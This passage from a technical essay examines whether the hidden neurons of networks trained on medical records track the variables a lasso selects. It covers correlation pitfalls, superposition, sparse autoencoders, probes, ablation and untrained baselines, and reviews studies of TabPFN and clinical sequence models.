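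The weights of a first-layer neuron show which input variables it uses. In deeper layers, the analyst can remove from both the neuron's activation and haemoglobin whatever haematocrit predicts, then correlate what remains. In this example, haematocrit fully predicts the neuron's activation, so the neuron has no separate link to haemoglobin. The analyst can also break the correlation in the inputs. *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning* (2024) measured how neurons responded to colour, number or size by generating 20 images for each of six values of the property and drawing the other properties at random. It averaged the results over 900 networks. Shuffling each column of a hospital table separately also breaks the correlation, but it creates patients who could not exist, with high haemoglobin and very low haematocrit, and the network's activations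 for them may differ from its activations for real people.

The other kind of spurious match comes from searching through many neurons. For example, suppose a network has 100 independent standardised inputs and 512 linear neurons whose weights are random normal draws. A neuron's correlation with variable $j$ is its weight on $j$ divided by the length of its weight vector. This correlation is typically about 0.1 in absolute value, but the largest among the 512 neurons is about 0.31 for a typical variable and about 0.42 for the variable with the strongest match.

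These correlations are real, so a larger sample doesn't remove them. With 10,000 patients, more than 60% of all pairs in this random network would pass the corrected cutoff of 0.05. The correction rules out sampling noise, but only the untrained baseline tests whether training produced the correlation.

### Low correlations despite perfect encoding

A Hadamard matrix is a square table of $+1$s and $-1$s whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. The version with four rows, divided by two, defines four neurons:

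$$\begin{pmatrix}h_1\\h_2\\h_3\\h_4\end{pmatrix}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_3\\x_4\end{pmatrix}.$$

With independent standardised inputs, every neuron has a correlation of 0.5 in absolute value with every input. Yet $x_1=(h_1+h_2+h_3+h_4)/2$ exactly, and similar sums recover the others. The version with sixteen inputs divides by four:

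$$h=\tfrac14Hx,\qquad x=\tfrac14H^{\top}h.$$

No neuron now has a correlation above 0.25 with any input, but a linear probe still recovers all sixteen inputs without error. The information about each input is therefore distributed across neurons.

An untrained baseline does not help here and can mislead. If the sixteen neurons had random weights instead, a typical variable's highest correlation with any neuron would be about 0.5, twice as high as in the Hadamard layer. A trained network that scores below its untrained baseline may therefore have kept all the information and only spread it more evenly across neurons.

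Correlation can also understate a neuron that reads just one variable. Let $h=\max(0,x-1)$, with $x$ standard normal. The neuron is at zero for the 84% of patients below the threshold and rises with $x$ for the rest. The covariance of $h$ and $x$ equals the probability that $x$ exceeds 1, which is 0.159, and the standard deviation of $h$ is 0.262, so

$$\mathrm{Corr}(h,x)=\frac{0.159}{0.262}\approx0.61.$$

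Correlating ranks instead of values barely helps, giving 0.64, because most patients tie at zero. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, the ordinary correlation drops to 0.30, about the same as for a random neuron in the search above. A neuron that responds only to dangerously high potassium could therefore look random, even though it is arguably what an auditor would most like to find.

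The first section's four-neuron network also had correlations of about 0.61, but each of those neurons mixed age and visits equally. So a neuron that applies a threshold to one variable can have the same correlation as a neuron that mixes two. Plotting the activation against the variable distinguishes them, because the thresholded neuron produces a bent line and the mixed neuron produces a cloud of points.

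### More variables than neurons

The Hadamard layer has as many neurons as inputs, but a hospital table may have thousands of columns and a hidden layer only a few hundred neurons. No linear formula can then recover every column. Recovery is still possible if most columns are zero for each patient. Suppose three diagnoses add $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$ to the activations of two neurons. If no patient has more than one diagnosis, we can tell from the two activations which diagnosis a patient has. A patient with all three would have activations of $(0,0)$, the same as a patient with none.

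Researchers call this arrangement superposition. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) use a classical result about how many neurons a random linear layer needs for its inputs to be recovered exactly. If at most $k$ of $n$ variables are non-zero at a time, it needs on the order of $k\ln(n/k)$ neurons. The heart failure table has 3,338 columns, so if each patient has 20 non-zero entries, the formula gives about 100 neurons, although the true requirement could be several times larger. Exact recovery also requires a decoder that exploits the sparsity, so an ordinary linear probe would recover less.

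Superposition also affects comparisons between two networks. Liu and colleagues calculated how similar two layers are under standard measures when both hold the same uncorrelated variables but mix them at random. With $n$ variables and $m$ neurons, the similarity is roughly $m/(m+n)$. For 512 neurons and the heart failure columns, this is 0.13 out of a maximum of 1. In their simulations, pairs of systems that shared only some variables sometimes scored higher than pairs that shared all of them but compressed them more.

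*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes such a code in a real language model. Three neurons in one layer each respond to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else observed.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network meant to undo the mixing. It rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. An analyst could then correlate columns with the SAE's units instead of with neurons. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), using SAE units in place of neurons typically raised the measured similarity between small networks trained on artificial data and had a similar effect in image models.

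However, an SAE trained on hospital data would probably miss rare features, which include most diagnosis codes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth found 43%. With a hospital table, an analyst can check which columns the SAE missed because the columns are known, whereas nobody has a complete list of what a language model represents.

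Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a real language model with versions in which they froze some parts at random values or kept them close to their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. When single units had to identify a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. Because the scores are so close, an SAE needs its own random baseline.

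### Mutual information, probes and ablation

Correlation is only one of several ways to relate neurons to variables, and each answers a different question.

| Measurement | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Correlation | How closely does this neuron follow the variable along a straight line? |
| Mutual information | How much does this neuron's activation reveal about the variable, whatever the shape of the relation? |
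| Sparse probe | How well can a few neurons together predict the variable? |
| Probe on the whole layer | Can one work out the variable from the layer at all? |
| Ablation | How much does the prediction change without this neuron? |

Mutual information separates the two neurons that correlation could not, even if we record only whether each neuron is on or off. For $\max(0,x-1)$, the variable determines the state, so the two share all 0.63 bits of information in the state. For $\max(0,x_1+x_2)$, the state shares only 0.28 of a possible 1 bit with age, because it also depends on visits. Mutual information also detects the earlier second-layer neuron that computes $|x|$ and has zero correlation with $x$. It does not solve the haemoglobin problem, because a neuron that responds to haematocrit also shares a lot of information with haemoglobin. Estimates from a finite sample also tend to be too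 high, so they need to be compared with estimates from shuffled data.

Sparse probes show how widely a layer spreads a variable across its neurons. In the sixteen-neuron Hadamard layer, the best probe with $k$ neurons explains $k/16$ of a variable's variance, so one neuron explains about 6% and all sixteen are needed to explain all of it. In a layer with a neuron dedicated to the variable, that neuron alone would explain all of the variance. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* ranks neurons by a score such as the difference in mean activation between cases with and without a property, then fits probes with $k$ falling from 256 to 1.

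A good score from a sparse probe does not prove that it found the right neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from neurons in the language model BERT. With 30 neurons, accuracy was 81% when they were chosen at random and 93% when a lasso chose them. With 100 neurons, the gap narrowed to 92% versus 96%. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that such scores reflect both the quality of the probe and the quality of the neuron ranking. The neurons a lasso probe selects can also change from sample to sample, and Cavus and colleagues treat a list as unstable if its average Jaccard index across resamples is below 0.7.

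Antverg and Belinkov also show that a model can encode information without using it, so correlation and mutual information cannot establish that a model uses what a neuron encodes. Ablating the neuron, by fixing its activation at zero or at its average, tests this directly. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, ablating one neuron that responds to French text in a model with 70 million parameters increased the model's loss on French by 8% on average and barely affected other languages. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, ablating the corresponding neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%.

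The large model may still make substantial use of the fact that a text is French despite the small effect, because other neurons may carry the same information. If an MLP spreads an age effect of 0.9 log-odds per standard deviation evenly over ten identical neurons, removing one of them reduces the effect by only 0.09. Removing more and more neurons together exposes this redundancy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that redundancy may explain why studies that removed one neuron at a time reached conflicting conclusions about selective neurons (those that favour one class). According to *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the output.

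Even together, a correlation and an ablation do not show that the hidden layer carries a variable's effect to the prediction. A neuron can correlate with age but affect the output because it also carries information about visits. Lampinen and colleagues tested for this link with an intervention that works even when a property is encoded across many neurons. They predicted a layer's activations with the property present and with it absent, added or subtracted a multiple of the difference for each test case, and observed how the outputs changed. They could reverse the network's answer about either a simple property or a complicated one without changing its answer about the other, unless the intervention was extremely large. In a network trained on medical records with a single output, the equivalent test is to shift the activations as if the patient were older and check whether the predicted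 risk changes as much as it does when the analyst changes age in the input.

### What an untrained network already contains

A probe of a wide layer often succeeds even though the network has not learned the variable. The 512 random linear neurons in the example above are untrained, but they give 512 equations for 100 unknowns, so their activations determine every input exactly. If the neurons are rectifiers, about half are active for a typical patient, which still gives more than enough equations. A linear probe cannot adjust its weights to which neurons are active, but by my approximate calculation it would still explain roughly 90% of each variable's variance.

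Consistent with the arithmetic, a probe on the last hidden layer of an untrained MLP recovered an input with at least 98% accuracy in Lampinen and colleagues' setting with 32 yes-or-no inputs. Training can reduce this accuracy for variables that don't help predict the outcome. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained five-layer MLPs on 32 similar inputs, half of which carried a simple signal and half a complicated one. When a signal did not predict the outcome, a probe could still recover its individual inputs with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe accuracy of 80% for a diagnosis code could therefore mean that the network had partly discarded the code.

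Hermann and Lampinen also studied image classifiers in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. The property that was easier to decode before training was always much easier to decode afterwards. The other sometimes became harder to decode than in the untrained network. If the same holds for hospital tables, a network may favour one of two interchangeable columns because of how the columns enter the table, and the lasso may favour the other.

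Decoding a curve or an interaction from a hidden layer doesn't prove that the network learned it, because a random layer can make more than the raw columns available. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) proves that one layer of random neurons with a squared activation can make two groups separable by a linear probe even when no linear rule on the original inputs separates them. The proof assumes that each group lies on its own flat, low-dimensional surface. The layer's necessary width depends on the number of dimensions in which each group varies, not on the number of columns, which matters for hospital tables because their columns overlap so much. In the paper's experiments, groups that were separable before training stayed separable throughout it.

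SAEs have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often got interpretability scores close to those for trained models. The scores dropped to about chance when random noise replaced the input text, which suggests that much of the apparent structure came from the text. One difference was that the later layers of the trained models contained units that responded to a wider range of words.

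Even a rise above the untrained baseline doesn't measure how much the network relies on a variable. Lampinen and colleagues trained an MLP to report both a single input and whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It learned both perfectly, yet the single input accounted for far more of the last hidden layer's variance. That share is an average of the squared neuron-to-variable correlations, weighted by each neuron's variance, so it is closely related to this test. Teaching the network the harder odd-sum property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *Representation biases* (2025) gives another reason for the gap, which is that a network can represent a non-linear property in many non-equivalent ways, whereas the natural ways of representing a linear one are all linear transformations of each other.

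Linear correlation favours the lasso when selected and discarded variables are compared. The lasso selects variables with linear effects, which networks also tend to represent most strongly. A discarded variable with a U-shaped effect could matter just as much to the prediction and still correlate less with its best-matching neuron. Dividing each variable into bins and measuring how much of a neuron's variance the bins explain would remove part of this bias. The rest comes from the order in which the network learns, and the analyst can estimate it only by intervening on the activations.

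## What do individual neurons in models of medical records respond to?

No published study appears to have correlated the neurons of a network trained on hospital records with the variables that a lasso selected from the same records. The closest studies matched neurons with other things, such as diagnosis codes, or examined learned directions instead of neurons.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2020), in *The application of unsupervised deep learning in predictive models*, trained an autoencoder on patients' records and compared the predictive performance of models built on its features with that of a lasso and a random forest. They did not correlate the autoencoder's units with the lasso's variables, though this would have taken little extra work. Shickel and colleagues describe earlier work on clinical free text in which linear models trained on an autoencoder's output greatly outperformed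 linear models alone. This suggests the hidden layer held useful information, but it does not show what any one unit represented.

Toxicologists have come closer. *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features* describes earlier work that correlated the activations of hidden neurons with the presence of toxicophores, which are parts of a molecule known to make it toxic. This is the procedure from the previous section, except that the features come from expert knowledge instead of the lasso. That avoids the lasso's instability, but the correlations still need to be compared with those from an untrained network.

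According to *Biological interpretation of deep neural network for phenotype prediction*, most studies of networks for gene measurements identify the genes that influenced a prediction, and very few try to interpret the hidden neurons. Research on hospital records has a similar imbalance, perhaps because a doctor can check a ranking of input variables against medical knowledge but has no use for a neuron that hasn't been interpreted.

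### Early studies of hidden units

A few researchers examined hidden units in early clinical networks. *Natural Language Processing for EHR-Based Computational Phenotyping* (2018) describes how Che and colleagues trained deep networks on intensive care measurements, then analysed the hidden layers with causal inference methods. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) gives more detail on related work by Kale and colleagues, who used autoencoders on physiological time series.

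Kale and colleagues first looked for the hidden units most likely to cause the outcome. They used pairwise LiNGAM, a method that uses the distributions of two quantities to estimate which one is more likely to cause the other. For each top unit, they then averaged the time series that activated it most strongly and interpreted the average as a clinical pattern.

Averaging the features of the patients who activate a neuron most strongly can reveal that it responds to a mixture of features, which a single correlation would hide. For example, the neuron $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$ from the first section combines standardised age, $x_1$, and standardised visit count, $x_2$. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the 1% of patients with the highest activations are on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in both, so a reader who saw that average would not conclude that the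 neuron responds to age alone.

However, the method does not separate correlated columns. If a neuron responds only to haematocrit, the patients who activate it most strongly will also have high haemoglobin, so a clinician could not tell which column the network uses. The average also describes only the patients at one end of the neuron's activation range.

The causal ranking doesn't show that a prediction model relies on a unit, because it concerns how the unit relates to the outcome across patients. Ablating the unit would test whether the model relies on it.

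### Diagnosis codes and single neurons in TabPFN

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) is the study closest to the direct test. It uses a table of hospital data and measures every neuron to look for ones that respond to a single diagnosis. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience that some brain cells respond to only one concept, such as one's grandmother.

Their network was TabPFN, a transformer for tables that its developers pretrained on synthetic data. A user supplies a table of patients with known outcomes along with the new patients, and TabPFN predicts the new patients' outcomes without changing its weights. It therefore takes the hospital's records as input but, unlike an MLP, never trains on them.

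The records came from emergency department visits at a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. The table had 64 input variables, including vital signs, the patient's main complaint and counts of earlier visits. Knauer and Rodner predicted four outcomes: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these two, and hospitalisation. They cut the training tables to between 512 and 10,000 visits, partly to balance the outcomes and partly because TabPFN accepts only a limited number of rows. The AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.88, which matched the best models in an earlier benchmark on the same data.

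TabPFN had 12 layers of 192 neurons each, or 2,304 in total, where a neuron is one of the numbers that a layer passes to the next. The researchers used the diagnosis codes recorded for each visit as concepts, at three levels of detail: 5,684 specific codes (such as cardiogenic shock), 1,239 categories (such as shock), and 24 broad groups of codes that share a first letter.

They scored each pair of neuron and code in two steps. Let $I_{ij}$ be the mutual information between neuron $i$ and code $j$, and let $N$ be the number of neurons. The surprisal of the pair is

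$$s_{ij}=-\log\left(\frac{\text{number of neurons } n \text{ with } I_{nj}\ge I_{ij}}{N}\right).$$

A neuron that shares more information with heart failure than any other neuron does has a surprisal of $\log 2304=7.74$ for heart failure. A neuron in the middle of the ranking has a surprisal of $\log 2=0.69$. The selectivity is the share of a neuron's total surprisal that comes from one code:

$$\mathrm{selectivity}_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{c}s_{ic}}.$$

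If a neuron ranks first for heart failure and in the middle for three other codes, its selectivity for heart failure is $7.74/(7.74+3\times0.69)=0.79$. If it ranks in the middle for 23 other codes instead of three, its selectivity drops to 0.33. Interpreting a selectivity therefore requires knowing the number of codes in the search.

Most neurons had low scores for every code. For each outcome, the table shows the neuron and code with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity. The ranks follow from the reported surprisals. The last column lists the three input variables that shared the most information with the neuron among patients who had the code.

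| Outcome | Code group | Neuron's rank for the group | Selectivity | Adjusted p-value | Most informative input variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 5th | 0.73 | 0.000002 | Intensive care admissions in the past year, heart rate, hypothyroidism |
| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.62 | 0.006 | Hospitalisations in the past three months, oxygen saturation, urgency score |
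| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.53 | 0.89 | Emergency visits in the past month, breathing rate, dementia |
| Death or transfer | Transport accidents | 1st | 0.30 | 1.00 | Emergency visits in the past three months, pain score, irregular heartbeat |

Knauer and Rodner conclude that interpretable neurons can emerge without special design, but they found no neuron that responds almost exclusively to one concept. The best pair reached statistical significance for two of the four outcomes.

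Even this modest conclusion may be too strong, because the scores depend on ranks. Unless neurons tie, one neuron has the maximum surprisal for each code in any network, even one with random weights, so a surprisal of 7.74 does not show that the neuron and the code are closely related. Surprisal also cannot reach significance by itself, because the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 2,304, and the correction for testing every pair raises it above 1. The researchers note that significance depends in practice on selectivity alone.

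High selectivity is also ambiguous. For the neuron matched with congenital malformations, the surprisals for all codes add up to about $6.13/0.73=8.4$, which leaves only 2.3 for all the other groups combined. A neuron with random ranks would average about 1 for each group, so this neuron is among the least informative in the network about almost every other diagnosis. It could be devoted to congenital malformations, or it could carry little information about any diagnosis and be associated with one group by chance. The significance test assumes that a neuron's surprisals for different codes are independent, but a generally uninformative neuron violates this assumption because it ranks low for almost every code.

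The medical interpretation is uncertain too. Knauer and Rodner suggest that the neuron in the second row may combine high urgency and low oxygen saturation as signs of a chest injury from a traffic accident. Recent hospitalisations, the other variable listed for this neuron, have no obvious connection with such an injury.

The last column of the table is the study's closest equivalent to a neuron-to-variable test. All four neurons shared information with a count of earlier hospital or emergency visits. The lasso in the Queensland readmission data also ranked earlier inpatient stays first, so the two kinds of model may emphasise similar information. But the researchers chose these four neurons for their association with diagnosis codes, the two studies' outcomes differ, and nobody fitted a lasso to this study's data.

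### Fewer than one neuron in a hundred

*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), a follow-up study by the same group, fixes several of these problems. It presents an interactive tool for exploring neurons and demonstrates it on the same emergency department data. The study replaces surprisal with the mutual information itself, scaled from 0 to 1, so a high score now means a strong association. Selectivity is the share of a neuron's total mutual information that comes from one code.

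They tested significance with the shuffling method from the previous section, keeping each patient's diagnoses together. They also removed training patients who appeared in the test set and dropped codes with a prevalence below 100. That left 354 specific codes, 282 categories and all 24 broad groups.

The newer version of TabPFN in this study has 24 layers, so it has 4,608 neurons by the same count. Fewer than 1% of them, at most 46, were both significantly associated with a code and selective for it. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.85.

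The best pairs no longer included transport accidents or congenital malformations. For death in hospital, they involved cancers, obesity, disorders of fluid and electrolyte balance, and diseases of the circulation. Mental disorders and depression appeared for the other three outcomes, and heart failure appeared for hospitalisation. The model, the scores and the data preparation all changed together, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Still, a reasonable change of method evidently produces different pairs.

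One neuron in the network's earliest layer responded to a code for disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance. Its score for volume depletion, a related code, was 0.12 lower, even though a single column in the input table covers both. Knauer and colleagues consider this consistent with the network distinguishing conditions within that column. But patients with the two codes may also differ in age, vital signs or other inputs, and the neuron may be responding to those differences.

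The other neuron, in a late layer, responded to circulatory disease in general. Among patients with such a disease, the columns for irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure were two of the four inputs that shared the most information with the neuron. If a lasso kept only one of those columns, the neuron might correlate only modestly with that column, even though both models were using circulatory disease to predict the outcome. Grouping the columns before the comparison, as with haemoglobin and haematocrit, would reduce this problem.

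Both studies report that sparse probes missed neuron-code pairs that the full search found. Much of the search's advantage comes from how the studies compared the methods. The search scores every pair on the researchers' own two measures, so no other method can find a pair that scores higher on them than its best pairs. The probes selected neurons by how well they predicted a code, regardless of how selective they were.

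Neither study includes a TabPFN with random weights, so some of the significant pairs might also appear in an untrained network.

These results also bear only indirectly on whether an MLP recovers the features that a lasso selects. TabPFN was trained on synthetic tables, so a neuron that responds to heart failure cannot have learned to do so from patients with heart failure. Its response may also depend on the table supplied with the patient. In the original study, the weights were the same for all four outcomes, but the best pair involved a different neuron each time. The targets were diagnoses from the visit, most of which have no separate column in the input. A direct test on these data would fit a lasso to the 64 columns, use the columns it selects as targets instead of the diagnosis codes, and repeat the search on an MLP trained on the same table.

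### Learned features in models that read event sequences

Other recent work on medical records has looked for directions in a layer's activations instead of single neurons. *Glyph* (2026), a system for scientific discovery from clinical data, uses an SAE with 8,192 units, one for each direction. It gives the usual reason for looking at directions, that individual dimensions of a clinical model's internal representation typically mix unrelated concepts.

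The most detailed measurements come from Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*. Their network, FlatASCEND, has 14.5 million parameters and reads a patient's record as a sequence of events. Each event is a token, such as a prescription for metformin or a blood sugar result in the fourth fifth of its range. There are 220 to 239 types of token, depending on the version. The network trains by predicting the next event and the time until it occurs.

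Unlike an MLP on a table, FlatASCEND reads a sequence with no columns, so a continuous variable such as sodium becomes several separate tokens. It produces new activations at every event, rather than one set per patient. It is also trained to predict everything that happens to a patient, so it may learn to represent variables that a lasso for readmission would drop.

Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,072 units at ten points in the network and allowed 16 units to be active for each event. The table gives the results for layer 0 (the input to the first layer) and layer 6, using records from about 19,000 outpatients.

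| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Units active on only one type of token | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per unit | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Units active in only one category, such as drugs | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Units that recur across three random seeds | 42.3% | 21.0% |

Almost half the units near the input track a single kind of event. This is weak evidence of learning, because layer 0 contains little more than a code for the current token. The SAE has about 14 units for each of the 220 token types, so it could probably identify most token types even if the network's weights were random.

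At layer 6, only about 15 of the 3,072 units respond to a single token type. One unit that comes close responds mainly to sodium results in the middle fifth of the range. In the intensive care version, warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, accounts for 84% of another unit's activity. Most units respond to a broader pattern. One is active for benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which together suggest a sedated patient on a ventilator. Another responds to a combination of high troponin (a sign of heart damage), a high white cell count and electrolyte replacement, and was the strongest single predictor of death.

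A unit that is active on 30 kinds of token may still represent only one piece of information. For example, a unit that represents kidney failure could stay active on every event after the diagnosis, including blood tests and prescriptions. It would count as a complex unit in the table even though it tracks one yes-or-no variable. Counting token types does not reveal this, but correlating the unit's activity with each patient's diagnoses would.

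The low recurrence at layer 6 is a serious problem for naming individual units. Sainsbury and colleagues counted a unit as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its match in the other runs. Two random directions in the network's 384 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.05, so the matches are not accidental. But roughly four out of five units changed with the seed, and the researchers advise treating individual units as illustrations. Lasso selections are unstable too, so comparing a lasso with one SAE would mean comparing two unstable lists.

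The units also lost information. Sainsbury and colleagues used logistic regression to predict death from the SAE units at layer 6, from the layer's original activations, and from simple counts of each token type. They limited the records to an early period so that events such as comfort care orders would not give away the outcome. The third row of the table is based on only 41 deaths.

| Patients and period observed | SAE units | Original activations | Token counts |
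|---|---|---|---|
| 208 American hospitals, first 48 hours of intensive care | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| One Boston hospital, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| Outpatients, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

In two of the three settings, counts of the input events predicted death better than the SAE units did. The original activations did best in all three, so the layer contained information that the units missed. Failing to find a selected variable among the units would therefore be weak evidence that the network lacks it. Replacing the regression's squared penalty with an L1 penalty would give a lasso on the event counts, which would select variables in the same vocabulary as the units.

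Sainsbury and colleagues tested whether the network uses the units that respond to a high INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, but the results were inconclusive. Warfarin raises the INR, and the network's simulated patients show this effect. In four experiments, the researchers switched off or weakened these units. The effect of warfarin became smaller in three of them, but the reduction never exceeded the range they saw with randomly chosen units.

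*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* reports more encouraging results for another model of event sequences, also trained on records from the Boston hospital. The researchers used a language model to describe what each SAE unit responds to, and the resulting concepts were organised differently from the official diagnosis codes. Some single units were candidate matches for known clinical syndromes. The researchers also traced how units in earlier layers contribute to these candidate units by altering activations and observing the effect on later units.

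If a network groups patients by syndrome, the diagnosis codes that a sparse linear model selects may be the wrong features to look for in its units. A unit for a syndrome could combine several codes with drugs and test results, and correlate only moderately with each. In the study's own check, the activations of its units aligned with groups of held-out diagnoses, which is compatible with this. Descriptions from a language model are weaker evidence because, as the previous section explained, SAEs trained on language models with random weights can also score well on interpretability.

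### Units tied to variables by design

Another approach is to build the link between units and variables into the SAE. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, did this for networks that predict death, readmission or a long stay from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They arranged each network's activations in a grid with one cell for each variable at each time, using about 130 variables. The activation of unit $k$ at time $t$ is

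$$a_k(t)=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{v}w_{kv}\,\big(H_{tv}\cdot d_k\big)\Big).$$

Here $H_{tv}$ is the network's representation of variable $v$ at time $t$, and the sum covers only variables measured at that time. The direction $d_k$ determines what the unit reads from each representation, and $b_k$ is a constant. The weights $w_{kv}$ are zero for all but a few variables. Each unit also has up to four time windows outside which it has little or no effect.

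The result is 1,280 units, each with a short list of named variables. A separate component picks the units that account for a patient's prediction. Four clinicians gave the units average plausibility ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 on a Likert scale, which usually runs to 5. In four of the five networks they tested, Yeo and colleagues found that removing the measurements their method marked as important changed predictions more than removing those marked by competing methods.

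The short lists are not evidence that the networks themselves contain units for a few variables, because the design forces every unit to have a short list. A penalty during training also encourages each unit to draw its variables from one clinical system, such as the heart or the kidneys, which probably makes the units look more plausible to clinicians. Each representation $H_{tv}$ in the grid belongs to variable $v$ by position, but the network may already have mixed in information from other variables, so a unit whose list contains only creatinine could respond to other variables too.

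The selected units are better evidence of which variables the network relies on. An analyst could collect the variables on their lists across many patients and compare them with the set a lasso selects, using the stability checks described earlier. This would test whether the two models use the same measurements, but not whether single neurons track them.

XNNTab applies a similar idea to ordinary tables. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* describes it as a network with an SAE in the layer used for prediction. An automated method gives each SAE unit a meaning that a person can understand, and the prediction is a linear combination of the units. For a yes-or-no outcome, one can write it as

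$$\text{log-odds}=c_0+\sum_k c_k z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the activation of unit $k$ and $c_k$ its coefficient. This has the same form as the lasso's log-odds, with learned features in place of input variables. The study reports accuracy equal to or better than that of networks without this restriction, so interpretable units need not make predictions worse.

XNNTab's coefficients are still not directly comparable with a lasso's. A unit might respond to patients over 75 with several recent visits, so age and visits would share one coefficient, and age might contribute to other units as well. To compare the two models, an analyst would first have to work out which columns each unit depends on. XNNTab also makes its predictions through the SAE, a layer that an ordinary MLP lacks, so a unit for age in XNNTab would not imply that a standard network trained on the same table has an age neuron.
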